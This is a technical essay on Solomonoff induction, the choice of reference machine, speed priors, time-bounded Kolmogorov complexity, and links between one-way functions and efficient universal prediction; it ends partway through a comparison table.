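The bound contains $K(\mu)$, the length of the shortest program for $\mu$, which depends on the reference machine. Switching to another machine increases this length by at most the length of a translator between the two. If the translator takes 10,000 bits, an environment whose shortest program is 1,000 bits on the first machine needs at most 11,000 bits on the second, and the limit on squared error rises from 693 to at most about 7,600. This limit is still finite, so the predictor built on the second machine also converges.

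Changing the machine matters a great deal before convergence. For any short record and any continuation, one can build a machine whose predictor gives that continuation a high probability. Sterkenburg adds that, for any fixed sequence, we can choose two machines whose probabilities for it differ by any ratio. Even in the long run, agreement holds only with probability 1 for data from the environments in the mixture. For any two universal predictors, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge.

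Rathmanner and Hutter's main reply is that real predictors already have background knowledge. They propose putting all the relevant knowledge, in the extreme case the whole of science, before the data. The combined string is then so long that the choice of machine should hardly affect the predictions that follow. This works against hypotheses that conflict with the background knowledge, but not against one that agrees with the whole of science up to today and departs from it tomorrow, because the background data fit that hypothesis perfectly. Only the length of its program counts against it, and on a sufficiently odd machine that program is short. Ruling out such machines still requires a notion of naturalness. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that people may find it easier to agree on a natural way of encoding machines as bit strings than on a natural machine, though they concede that the core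 problem remains.

A bad choice of universal prior does more lasting harm to an agent that acts than to one that only predicts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, an ideal agent that picks the actions with the highest expected reward under a universal mixture. They fixed an arbitrary computable policy, such as "do nothing", and put a very large weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. With rewards between 0 and 1, one version of this prior keeps the agent on the policy for as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01. While the agent obeys, it never sees evidence against the threat, because the threatening environment produces the same observations as the ordinary mixture, so the threat's probability stays at 99 per cent indefinitely.

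A pure predictor cannot get stuck in this way. It receives the next symbol whatever it predicted, so a hypothesis that keeps predicting badly loses weight. Leike and Hutter accept that, for deterministic sequences, changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. They also note that if the shortest program for the sequence has more than $m$ bits, there is no guarantee of fewer than $m$ errors in the first $m$ predictions.

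### Does the theorem justify a preference for simplicity?

Rathmanner and Hutter think that the theory provides "a fundamental justification for Occam's razor". They start by treating all programs of some great length $\ell$ as equally likely. A 200-bit program that ignores any bits after its own can be extended to length $\ell$ in $2^{\ell-200}$ ways. These extensions all produce the same output, and they make up a fraction $2^{-200}$ of all programs of length $\ell$. For a 300-bit program, the fraction is only $2^{-300}$. Treating programs equally therefore favors outputs that have short programs, without any assumption that the world is simple.

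One of Sterkenburg's two objections is that the link to program length is only one of many ways to describe these predictors. The preference for short programs depends on feeding the machine fair coin tosses. If the coin lands on 1 nine times in ten, a program's weight depends on how many ones it contains as well as on its length. Yet across all suitable reference machines, the biased coin gives exactly the same set of predictors as the fair one.

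His other objection concerns the proof of the error bound, which uses only dominance. Any positive weight $w$ for the true environment gives a limit of $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, whether or not the weights favour short programs. A construction from Leike and Hutter's paper makes the point vivid. Take any computable environment $\rho$, however baroque, and predict with

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\xi(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(x)$$

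This is also a universal mixture. It gives every string at least half the probability that $\xi$ gives it, so its log loss is at most one bit higher. So someone who starts with even odds on a very complicated theory has almost the same guarantee as someone who follows Occam's razor.

Lang sets out a reply to this. For any rival weighting that a program can approximate from below, there is a positive constant such that $2^{-K(\nu)}$ is at least that constant times the rival weight for every environment $\nu$. The rival can therefore improve on the universal prior's bound by at most a fixed number of bits. But that number can be huge. If $\rho$ has a complexity of a million bits, the half-and-half mixture is better by almost a million bits when $\rho$ is true.

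Sterkenburg has the stronger argument on this point. The bound is small when the environment has a short program in the chosen language, so a preference for simplicity works well in a world that is simple in that language. The success of short physical laws suggests that our world is simple in this way, but that inference relies on past success, so Hume's objection applies to it.

### Computability as an assumption and as a limit

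The error bound also assumes that the data come from a computable environment. The Church–Turing thesis does not justify this assumption, because it concerns what a person can calculate by following a fixed procedure, not what nature can do. Rathmanner and Hutter answer that every physical system we know of is computable. Sterkenburg finds this claim hard to evaluate, and cites the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that, as far as he knows, nature does not share the computational limits of statisticians.

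Comparing predictors with each other avoids the assumption that the environment is computable. The inequality for log loss holds on every string, whatever produced it, so Solomonoff induction loses at most $K(\rho)$ bits more than any computable predictor $\rho$. Suppose a coin's bias is an uncomputable number. No program specifies that environment exactly, but Laplace's rule learns the bias from the tosses and has a very short program, so the universal predictor's loss is at most a few bits more than that of Laplace's rule. Anyone whose own methods are computable could accept this as the best attainable result, even without a view about the nature of the universe.

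The winner of this comparison is not computable. Hilary Putnam gave the underlying argument in 1963 as an objection to Carnap's inductive logic. He showed that every computable predictor fails completely on some computable sequence. To construct the sequence, we run the predictor at each step on the bits so far and write down the bit to which it gives the lower probability, or a 0 if there is a tie. The predictor never gives the bit that occurs a probability above a half, so its loss is at least one bit at every step. But the sequence is computable, since this procedure is a program for it, and a predictor that contains the program makes no errors.

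Levin's enlarged list of environments includes the universal mixture, but Putnam's argument still applies to any computable forecasts made from that mixture. A program can approximate $M(x)$ from below, with estimates that never get worse. A forecast, however, is a ratio of two such numbers, and the estimates of a ratio can move up and down. They converge to the right value, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one, and no program can compute in general how far off the current estimate is. Anyone who needs a forecast today has to stop somewhere, and if the stopping rule is computable, so is the resulting forecast, which makes it subject to Putnam's argument. Sterkenburg concludes that no universal prediction method exists.

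Defenders usually answer, in Solomonoff's phrase, that the predictor is a "gold standard" for methods that people can run. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect play in chess. No computer will ever search the whole tree of possible games to find the best move in every position, but a program that searched a small part of the tree beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the theory, because all correct searches of the full chess tree agree on the value of a position, while the standard for prediction depends on the choice of reference machine. Sterkenburg adds that for any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and a cut-off that make the predictor count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore excludes no computable predictor, and in his view amounts to including as many hypotheses as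 possible.

### What computable approximations lose

Defenders answer the charge that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that the predictors converge as data accumulate, and the charge that the predictor is uncomputable by saying that we can approximate it. Sterkenburg relays the objection that they must choose between these replies, because the convergence results rest on dominance and a computable approximation cannot dominate all computable environments. By Putnam's argument, it gives some computable sequence a probability that shrinks to zero. Two approximations can fail on different sequences, in which case nothing guarantees that they will ever agree, and more shared evidence may even drive them further apart.

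A defender might require all acceptable approximations to fail on the same computable sequences. That would restore agreement, but it rules out those sequences in advance, which assumes more about the world than that it is computable. A defender could also say that the approximation is only a calculating aid, and that the reasoner's real probabilities are the uncomputable ones. It is hard to see what would make this true of a physical system, since everything it does depends on the numbers it can compute.

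A more modest defence seems to me stronger than either, if "universal" is taken less literally.

Every computable mixture keeps the dominance bound for the hypotheses it contains. Context tree weighting, which Rathmanner and Hutter single out, averages over all the rules that forecast a bit from at most $d$ preceding bits, where a rule may look further back in some contexts than in others. There are 458,330 ways to choose how far back to look when $d$ is 5, and the number roughly squares each time $d$ increases by 1, yet the method uses a single data structure to compute the whole average exactly and quickly. Its guarantee covers only data that one of these rules describes.

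Putnam's construction also limits how simple a good predictor can be. The program for the hostile sequence consists of the predictor plus a short instruction to do the opposite of what it predicts. If the instruction takes 100 bits, a predictor of a million bits fails on a sequence whose complexity is at most 1,000,100 bits. So a computable predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must itself have a complexity of at least about $n$. Shane Legg drew this conclusion in 2006, against the hope that Solomonoff's theory would have an equally elegant computable version. He also showed that beyond some level of complexity, a given formal system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even though such predictors exist.

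Legg's result allows for short learning programs that acquire their complexity from data. A short program that has stored a large library is a complex predictor, and it can succeed on sequences that the program could not learn without the library. The result also depends on allowing sequences that take arbitrarily long to compute. For example, suppose a predictor mixes all programs but drops any that needs more than $n^2$ steps to produce its first $n$ bits. This predictor can be described by a short program, but it learns every sequence that some program can generate within the limit, however long that program is. The sequence that defeats it takes too many steps to fall within the limit, because computing it requires running the predictor, and the number of programs the predictor has to run doubles with every bit of program length.

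## Programs with time limits: efficient machines against unlimited ones

The universal prior ignores running time, which is partly why the universal predictor is uncomputable. Priors that also count running time are computable, but their error bounds are weaker and they depend more heavily on the reference machine.

### Whole universes as cheap explanations

Suppose the data are temperature readings from one weather station. A program could model them directly, using facts about the local climate and the thermometer. Another program could simulate a whole universe from its laws and starting state, then read off the temperatures at the thermometer's location. This second program must contain the laws, the starting state and that location. If these take 3,000 bits together, it counts as a 3,000-bit explanation, even though running it means computing every star and ocean in that universe.

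The simulator would be much longer if it had to store the outcomes of chance events. Schmidhuber argues in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* that it may not have to, because a pseudo-random generator, a short program whose output looks like coin tosses, could supply all the apparent noise. He also describes short programs that compute all possible universes side by side. With one of these, the address has to specify the universe as well as the place, and specifying the universe takes about as many bits as stating its laws.

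The definition of $K$ does not penalize these programs, even though nobody could run them. The argument that the universal prior is malign starts from what the universes simulated by these programs might contain.

### A time limit or a price for time

The simplest remedy is a hard limit of $t$ steps:

$$K^t(x) = \min\{\,\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x \text{ within } t \text{ steps}\,\}$$

The limit usually depends on the length of the string, for instance $n^2$ steps for a string of $n$ bits. As $t$ grows, $K^t(x)$ never increases, and it eventually reaches $K(x)$. $K^t$ is computable, unlike $K$. Trying every candidate program for $t$ steps takes exponential time, though this doesn't rule out faster methods.

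A string's complexity can be much higher with a time limit than without one. Consider the first 1,000-bit string that no program shorter than 1,000 bits prints within $2^{100}$ steps. Such a string exists because there are $2^{1000}$ strings of that length and fewer shorter programs. With that time limit, its complexity is at least 1,000 bits. Without the limit, a program of perhaps 300 bits can find the string by running every program shorter than 1,000 bits for $2^{100}$ steps and printing the first 1,000-bit string that none of them prints. This takes something like $2^{1100}$ steps.

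Without a time limit, describing a pair of strings takes about as many bits as describing one string and then the other given the first. Goldberg and colleagues note that this property, called symmetry of information, does not hold in general for time-bounded measures. Two random 1,000-bit primes and their product are an example. With unlimited time, a program can recover the primes from the product with almost no extra bits. If factoring is as slow as people believe, a program with a modest time limit needs hundreds of extra bits to do so. Describing the product and then the primes therefore takes hundreds of bits more than describing the primes and multiplying them. This complicates prediction from code lengths, because the number of bits needed to describe a continuation given the past may no longer equal the total length with the continuation minus the length of the past alone.

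Levin's measure puts a price on time instead of a limit:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p\,\{\,\text{length}(p) + \log_2 t(p,x)\,\}$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to print $x$. Each doubling of the running time costs as much as one bit of length.

Suppose two programs print the same string. One has 100 bits and takes $2^{60}$ steps, which is about 37 years at a billion steps per second. The other has 130 bits and takes $2^{20}$ steps, or about a millisecond. The slow program is 30 bits shorter, so a prior based on length alone gives it about a billion times more weight. Levin's measure adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the length, which reverses the ranking: the slow program scores 100 + 60 = 160 and the fast one 130 + 20 = 150, where lower is better. Ranking by length with a hard limit of $2^{40}$ steps would exclude the slow program, while a limit of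 $2^{60}$ would allow it and rank it first again.

Because Levin's measure uses the logarithm of running time, it penalizes slow programs only lightly. Running for $10^{120}$ steps adds only 399 bits to a program's score. The 3,000-bit universe simulator would then score 3,399 bits and still beat a 10,000-bit direct model that runs almost instantly. The measure therefore rules out absurdly slow explanations only when there are faster ones of roughly similar length.

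### Levin's universal search

The rule that one extra bit of program length counts the same as a doubling of running time comes from Levin's universal search. This method looks for a solution that is easy to check, such as the factors of a large number, when we don't know which program would find it. In phase $i$, it runs every program of at most $i$ bits for $2^{i-\text{length}}$ steps and checks the outputs. A program one bit longer than another therefore gets half as much time, and every program's time doubles with each phase.

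With prefix-free programs, phase $i$ takes at most $2^i$ steps in total, by Kraft's inequality. A program of $\ell$ bits that needs $t$ steps finishes in the first phase for which $2^{i-\ell}$ is at least $t$, so $i$ is the program's value under Levin's measure, $\ell + \log_2 t$, rounded up. In the example, the search reaches the 130-bit program's answer in phase 150 and would not reach the 100-bit program's answer until phase 160, after about a thousand times as many steps.

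All the phases together take fewer than $4 \cdot 2^{\ell} \cdot t$ steps, not counting the time for checking. If some program solves problems of size $n$ in $n^3$ steps, the search solves them in a constant times $n^3$ steps, even if nobody has thought of that program. The search is therefore as fast as the best possible method, up to a constant factor. But that constant contains $2^{\ell}$, about $10^{39}$ for a 130-bit program. A computer performing $10^{18}$ steps per second would need about $4.5 \times 10^{19}$ years for phase 150.

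Other ways of sharing time among programs can be much slower. Schmidhuber compares Levin's method with a simpler one that lists all programs and gives the first program every second step, the next one every second remaining step, and so on. The $k$-th program runs slower by a factor of about $2^k$. If the programs are listed in order of length, a 130-bit program comes roughly $2^{130}$ places down, so its slowdown factor is about $2^{2^{130}}$. Both methods still have the same order of running time, because the slowdown factor does not depend on the size of the problem, so a guarantee about the order of running time can mean little in practice.

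### Priors that penalise slow programs

Schmidhuber turned this search into a prior. He considered the fastest way of computing all strings and postulated that the strings it cannot produce within time $t$ should have a total prior probability inversely proportional to $t$. To sample from the resulting speed prior, one tosses a coin until it lands heads and, if this takes $i$ tosses, runs the reference machine with an allowance of $2^i$ steps. Whenever the machine needs another bit of its program, one tosses the coin for it and halves the allowance. The prior probability of $x$ is the chance that the output begins with $x$.

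Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, compared this prior, which they call $S_{\text{Fast}}$, with a variant of their own that uses Levin's cost directly. Up to a constant factor for $S_{\text{Fast}}$, the two are

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) \approx \sum_{p} \frac{2^{-2\,\text{length}(p)}}{t(p,x)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p} \frac{2^{-\text{length}(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

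where both sums run over the programs whose output begins with $x$. Length counts twice in Schmidhuber's version, because each program bit requires a coin toss and also halves the remaining time. This changes the ranking in the example again:

| Prior | 100 bits, $2^{60}$ steps | 130 bits, $2^{20}$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | $2^{-100}$ | $2^{-130}$ |
| $S_{Kt}$ | $2^{-160}$ | $2^{-150}$ |
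| $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | $2^{-260}$ | $2^{-280}$ |

The original speed prior gives the slow program about a million times as much weight as the fast one. It penalises doubling the running time only as much as adding half a bit to the program's length, so the name "speed prior" is slightly misleading.

For both priors, fast programs eventually dominate. If some program prints the first $n$ symbols in $f(n)$ steps, the combined share of all programs that take much longer approaches zero as $n$ grows. But this can require a very large $n$. For $S_{Kt}$, suppose a 100-bit program takes $n$ steps and the slower programs take at least $n^2$. The proof bounds the slower programs' weight by $2^{100}/n$ times that of the fast program, which isn't a useful bound until the data are longer than about $10^{30}$ symbols.

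### Loss bounds and computing times

Before Filan and colleagues' work, the known guarantee for Schmidhuber's speed prior covered only data drawn from a similar prior. *The New AI*, a later article by Schmidhuber, bases this claim on the speed prior dominating the prior that generates the data. Filan and colleagues proved bounds for a more familiar class of environments, those whose probabilities a program can estimate to within a constant factor in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the data's length.

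For a deterministic sequence, the bound follows from the weight of one program. If a 1,000-bit program prints $n$ symbols in $n^2$ steps, its weight under $S_{Kt}$ is $2^{-1000}/n^2$. The predictor's log loss is then at most $1{,}000 + 2\log_2 n$ bits, or about 1,040 bits after a million symbols and 1,080 after a trillion. Solomonoff's predictor never loses more than 1,000 bits. Making the prior computable therefore results in an error bound that grows without limit, but very slowly. For $S_{\text{Fast}}$, the bound after a million symbols is 2,040 bits.

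For random environments, Filan and colleagues show that the $S_{Kt}$ predictor's expected loss exceeds that of someone who knows the true probabilities by at most

$$2D_n + 2\sqrt{L_n D_n}$$

where $L_n$ is the informed predictor's expected loss over $n$ symbols and $D_n$ grows at most in proportion to $\log n$. The loss here can be the number of wrong guesses, for example. The same formula holds for Solomonoff's predictor, but with a $D_n$ that stays below a fixed limit. If $L_n$ is 100,000 and $D_n$ is 50, the formula allows about 4,600 extra errors.

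The argument fails for $S_{\text{Fast}}$. A program that reproduces random data has to contain the random bits, and this prior counts each of them twice. The resulting bound on the predictor's disadvantage includes the entropy of the data, which grows in proportion to the number of tosses when the data are coin tosses. Filan and colleagues leave open whether $S_{\text{Fast}}$ predicts random sequences well, but suspect that no comparable bound holds.

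On computing time, the advantage goes the other way:

| Prior | Any string of $n$ bits | Start of a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | exponential | polynomial |
| $S_{Kt}$ | doubly exponential | exponential |

These are upper limits for close approximations. To approximate either prior, one runs the phases of Levin's search without its test and adds up the weights of the programs that have printed $x$. After $k$ phases, the uncounted part of $S_{\text{Fast}}$ is at most $2^{-k}$. For $S_{Kt}$ it could be as much as $2/(k+1)$, because there are enormous numbers of long programs and each one's weight is reduced only for its running time and, once, for its length. Making the uncounted part small enough can therefore take exponentially many phases, and each phase takes about twice as long as the one before.

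Even the polynomial entry has a large constant factor. The work for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ includes a factor of $2^{2\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the program that prints the sequence. For a program of only 100 bits, this factor is about $10^{60}$.

Neither prior has an approximation that runs in polynomial time on every string. Filan and colleagues prove this with Putnam's construction. If such an approximation existed, the sequence built to make it err at every step would be computable in polynomial time, but the loss bound allows only logarithmically many errors on such a sequence. Fixing the time limit in advance avoids this problem. Vladimir Vovk showed in 1989 that, for a chosen polynomial limit and a suitable limit on description length, a polynomial-time predictor can learn every environment within those limits. That predictor may fail to learn an environment that needs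 a higher power of $n$, whereas $S_{Kt}$ covers all polynomial limits at once. Vovk's restriction still looks more realistic, given how long $S_{Kt}$ takes to compute.

### Endless sequences and deep objects

A speed prior gives zero probability to every endless sequence. Printing $n$ symbols takes at least $n$ steps, so under $S_{Kt}$ the weight of a program of length $\ell$ is at most $2^{-\ell}/n$ after $n$ symbols, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Schmidhuber applied this to cosmology. If our universe is a draw from the speed prior, the probability that it will last $2^k$ times as long as it has so far is at most $2^{-k}$. Events that look random, such as neutron decay, must also then follow a short and fast program. He accepts that this runs against mainstream physics. He bases the premise on the argument that a hypothetical programmer simulating every universe would choose the fastest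 method, not on physical evidence.

The vanishing weights do little harm to a mixture, because a forecast depends on the ratio of two probabilities and running time also lowers the weights of all the competing programs. But they are a problem for a learner that relies on its single most probable model, because the standard guarantees for such a learner require the true environment to have a positive prior weight.

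*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) avoided the problem by penalising models for the memory they use within an episode. Its agent works in separate episodes and relies on its most probable model of the world. A model gets a weight proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1 and $\ell$ is now the number of memory cells the model may use while computing one episode's observations and rewards. Between episodes, the model can use unlimited memory but cannot produce output. It can therefore describe a world that goes on forever without losing weight as the episodes pass.

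This penalty on memory is much harsher than Levin's on time. With $\beta = 1/2$, going from 1,000 cells to 2,000 adds 1,000 bits to the penalty, while doubling the time adds one. Cohen and colleagues chose it as a safety measure. They prove that a small enough $\beta$ makes it as likely as desired that, from some point on, the agent's preferred model uses no more memory than a perfectly accurate one. But with a smaller $\beta$, the agent also needs more evidence before it adopts an accurate model that uses a lot of memory.

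Limited and unlimited machines differ most on objects with high logical depth, a concept from Charles Bennett. In its simplest form, the depth of a string is the running time of its shortest program. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because their shortest program contains them and just copies them out. The 1,000-bit string that no quick shorter program prints is deep, because computing it from its short description requires an enormous search.

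The simplest definition of depth is fragile, because a program one bit longer than the shortest might be vastly faster. Bennett's full definition therefore uses the running time of the fastest program whose length is within a chosen number of bits of the minimum. If the 100-bit program in the earlier example is the shortest for its string, the depth is $2^{60}$ steps with no allowance, but at most $2^{20}$ with an allowance of 30 bits. Deep objects have small $K$ but large $K^t$ for any modest time limit $t$, so a predictor under that limit has to treat them largely as noise.

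### Slowdown and the choice of machine

Changing the reference machine alters $K$ by at most a constant, the length of a translator, but it can change running times by more than a constant factor. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) contrasts Turing's original universal machine, which in the worst case multiplies a program's running time by the size of its whole working memory, with interpreters that slow a program down by a factor independent of its data.

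For about forty years, machines with very few states and symbols looked far worse because the known simulations took exponentially long, so $t$ steps might become something like $2^t$. The time term in Levin's measure would then be $t$ bits instead of $\log_2 t$, or about a million bits for a program of $2^{20}$ steps. *On the time complexity of 2-tag systems and small universal Turing machines* reduced the time to the order of $t^8(\log t)^4$. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) reports a further reduction to $t^4(\log t)^2$, along with slightly larger machines that need only $t^2$.

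Even a quadratic slowdown can change which explanation ranks first under Levin's measure, where lower scores are better. A 100-bit program that runs for $2^{40}$ steps scores 140, and a 130-bit program that runs for $2^{20}$ steps scores 150. On a machine that squares both running times, the scores become 180 and 170, so the order reverses. A translator alone could not reverse the order, because it adds the same number of bits to both programs. Filan and colleagues assume a reference machine with at most polynomial slowdown, and their loss bounds for $S_{Kt}$ depend on this assumption.

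Universal machines also differ in whether a running program can create new code and execute it at full speed. Standard C, for example, has no instruction that treats a string as a C program and runs it as fast as compiled code. A C program can contain an interpreter, but each interpreted step might then take about 30 ordinary ones. This matters for hypotheses that work out their own prediction methods as they go. A 32-fold slowdown adds only 5 bits under Levin's measure, but it could exclude such a hypothesis entirely under a strict time limit. Cohen and colleagues count memory on a separate Turing machine for each model, rather than on one shared universal machine, so if a model invents a new algorithm, the overhead of simulating it counts against the model.

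### Classical and quantum machines

Müller (2007), in *On the Quantum Kolmogorov Complexity of Classical Strings*, proved that for ordinary strings of 0s and 1s, the shortest quantum program and the shortest classical program have the same length up to a constant, so quantum computers make no important difference to $K$. It is easy to show that the quantum program is at most a constant longer, because a quantum computer can run any reversible classical computation, and Bennett had shown that a classical computer can be made reversible.

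In the other direction, a classical program simulates the quantum computer on a fine grid of inputs of up to $n$ quantum bits and lists the ordinary strings that come out. There are infinitely many quantum inputs, but Müller shows that they can produce at most $2^{n+1}$ different ordinary strings with sufficiently high accuracy, so $n+1$ bits are enough to pick out any one of them. The simulation is extremely slow, but $K$ does not depend on running time.

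With a time limit, the length of the shortest program can depend heavily on the type of machine. One example is the list of prime factors of the whole number formed by the first 2,000 binary digits of π. A short quantum program could compute the digits and then factor the number with Shor's algorithm, which runs in polynomial time. No known classical algorithm factors large numbers in polynomial time, so a classical program under a tight limit might have to store much of the answer.

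The same difference affects which theory of physics a time-limited predictor prefers. The straightforward simulation of $n$ interacting two-state particles on a classical machine tracks $2^n$ numbers. Levin's measure then adds at least 300 bits for running time when there are 300 particles, and at least $10^{25}$ bits for the roughly $10^{25}$ particles in a glass of water. A quantum machine could run many such simulations in time that grows only as a power of $n$, which adds perhaps a few hundred bits even for the glass of water. A speed prior on a classical reference machine may therefore rank a crude approximation far above the exact laws, although the program for the exact laws is short on both machines.

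## Whether short descriptions can be found efficiently

A stream cipher expands a secret key into a long sequence of bits, which is used to hide a message. Suppose a random 256-bit key produces a million bits. A program containing the key and the cipher's code might be 3,000 bits long and generate the stream in well under a second, so the stream has a short description even under a strict time limit. But if the cipher is secure, no feasible predictor that sees only the stream can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance.

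More data would not help. There are $2^{256}$ keys, and a wrong one matches the first 300 bits of the stream with probability about $2^{-300}$, so almost certainly only the right key fits. Anyone who knows the cipher therefore has enough information after 300 bits to predict the rest. The obstacle is the search, because trying all the keys at $10^{18}$ per second would take more than $10^{51}$ years.

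Solomonoff's predictor has unlimited time, so it loses at most about 3,000 bits on the whole stream. The program that generates the stream is fast, so the speed prior of Filan and colleagues does almost as well in principle, but computing the prior's forecasts takes exponential time. Penalising slow programs limits how long each hypothesis runs, but it doesn't limit the time a learner needs to find the right one.

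Such data are common. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) mentions JAX, a machine learning library that makes its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with a key.

### One-way functions and time-bounded complexity

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given $f(x)$ for a random $x$, every efficient (polynomial-time) algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input with that output. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, but modern cryptography depends on them. Any one-way function can be used to build a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator has this property exactly when no efficient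 algorithm can predict the next bit of its output noticeably better than chance.

A program that estimated time-bounded complexity efficiently would be such a test, because it would output about 3,000 for the million-bit stream and close to a million for almost any record of coin tosses. If one-way functions exist, no such program can exist.

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if computing $K^t$ is "mildly hard" on random strings, for a polynomial time limit $t$. Mildly hard means that every efficient algorithm gets the wrong answer on at least a fraction $1/p(n)$ of $n$-bit strings, for some fixed polynomial $p$. Always answering $n$ comes within about 20 bits of the truth for all but one string in a million, and the hardness lies in the rare strings that have a shorter description.

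Their candidate for a one-way function takes a length $\ell$ and a program, runs the program's first $\ell$ bits for $t$ steps, and outputs $\ell$ together with the result. Anyone who could invert this function could compute $K^t(z)$ by trying $\ell = 1, 2, 3$ and so on until the inverter found an $\ell$-bit program that prints $z$. However, an inverter need only work on most of the function's outputs, and these are not distributed like uniformly random strings. The proof uses the fact that every $n$-bit string has a program only slightly longer than itself, so no string is much rarer among the function's outputs than among uniformly random strings. An inverter that seldom fails on the function's outputs therefore also seldom fails on uniformly random strings.

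Levin remarks in his *Notes for Miscellaneous Lectures* that prediction is also a form of inversion. The time-bounded universal probability $Q^t(x)$ is the chance that a universal machine outputs $x$ when run for $t$ steps on coin tosses. To continue a sequence, one would choose at random among the coin tosses that lead to an output beginning with the observed data, and read off what comes next. This procedure, called universal extrapolation, inverts the easily computed function that turns coin tosses into outputs. It requires a random choice among the inputs with the right output, so finding an arbitrary one isn't enough. Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed in 1989 that if no one-way functions exist, efficient algorithms can also find nearly random inputs of this kind.

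Impagliazzo and Levin suggested in 1990 that universal induction is feasible exactly when there are no one-way functions. Their paper gave neither an exact statement nor a proof, according to *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025). Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) supplied both. Together with Liu and Pass's theorem, their result makes three statements equivalent: there are no one-way functions, an efficient algorithm can compute $K^t$ for most random strings, and an efficient algorithm can predict the output of most environments that a short, fast random program would generate.

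Drawing unconditional samples from $Q^t$ requires no such assumption, since one only has to toss coins and run the machine. For this reason, *Learning with Simulators* (2026) bases its learning method on approximate samples, which avoids computing the probability of any particular string.

### Solomonoff induction in polynomial time

The 2023 result covers most environments from a given source, whereas Solomonoff's theorem covers every environment with a short program. Hirahara and Nanashima's 2025 paper covers every environment with a short program that runs within a time limit. In its setting, an unknown random program of at most $s$ bits produces a sequence of $n$-bit symbols in at most $t$ steps. A forecast is accurate if the probability it gives each event is within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability, and the predictor must be accurate at all but a fraction $\delta$ of positions.

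With unlimited time, Solomonoff's error bound gives the necessary sequence length. It limits the total expected divergence to about $s$ bits, so over $m$ symbols, at most a fraction $\delta$ of positions can have a divergence above $s/(m\delta)$. A divergence of $d$ limits the forecast error to about $\sqrt{d}$. Once $m$ reaches about $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$, the error is therefore at most about $\varepsilon$ at all but a fraction $\delta$ of positions.

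To do this efficiently, Hirahara and Nanashima assume an efficient randomised algorithm that takes any string $x$ and any time limit $t$ and returns a number between $K(x)$ and $K^t(x)$, plus an error logarithmic in the length of $x$. The proof uses this algorithm to invert a wider class of functions than in the 2023 result. The algorithm doesn't provide forecasts directly, because its errors are too large for comparing continuations and there are too many long continuations to score.

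Universal extrapolation can still be slow. Its running time grows exponentially with a quantity called computational depth:

$$\text{cd}^t(x) = \log_2\frac{1}{Q^t(x)} - K(x)$$

Computational depth is roughly the number of bits that the time limit adds to the shortest description of $x$, whereas Bennett's logical depth counts steps. The encrypted stream has little computational depth, because its shortest description is presumably already a fast program. Extrapolation would therefore predict it quickly if there were no one-way functions. Data with high computational depth would still be hard to predict. For example, an environment's program can store a 1,000-bit string that only an enormous search could derive from a shorter description. The computational depth of its output may then be around 1,000 bits, and extrapolating from the whole history would take something like $2^{1000}$ steps.

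Hirahara and Nanashima avoid this by cutting the history into blocks. They give the universal machine all the completed blocks as advice, which its random programs can read. A program's output then has to match only the context, which is the part of the current block seen so far. Matching the context takes most of the time, and reading the advice takes little.

The saving comes from a chain rule. Under the assumption about estimating complexity, the depths of the blocks, each measured with the earlier blocks as advice, add up to at most the depth of the whole sequence plus a term of order $\log t$ for each block. If the whole sequence has a depth of 1,000 bits and there are 100 blocks, the average depth is at most 10 bits plus the logarithmic term. Leaving constants aside, the work for a typical block is then $2^{10}$ times a power of $t$, instead of $2^{1000}$. Extending earlier proofs in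 the obvious way gives a logarithmic term that grows with the square of the number of blocks, which is too large to be useful, so much of the paper is about removing the square.

The blocks also have to be long, because treating the past as advice can add about $\log t$ bits of divergence per block. If each symbol were its own block, the forecasts could be off by that much at every step. For $t = 10^9$, $\log t$ is about 30. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, each block needs about 30,000 symbols to make the divergence per symbol small enough. A source of 1,000 bits needs about 33 such blocks, or a million symbols in total, which matches the classical figure.

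This version has two drawbacks. The algorithm needs the length of the sequence in advance, and some blocks are much deeper than average, so covering all but a fraction $\delta$ of them takes $t^{O(1/\delta)}$ time. A more elaborate version removes the $1/\delta$ from the exponent by repeatedly merging neighbouring blocks that are easy to extrapolate. In each round at least three-quarters of the blocks are easy, so merging halves the number of blocks. After about $\log_2(1/\delta)$ rounds, nearly every original block has been easy at some stage, and the algorithm averages the forecasts from all the stages. The proof for this version requires far more data. The table gives sequence lengths for $s = 1{,}000$, $n = 1$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

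| Method | Symbols needed | Example | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's predictor | $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ | $10^6$ | not computable |
| Blocks of fixed length | $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ | $10^6$ | $t^{O(1/\delta)}$ |
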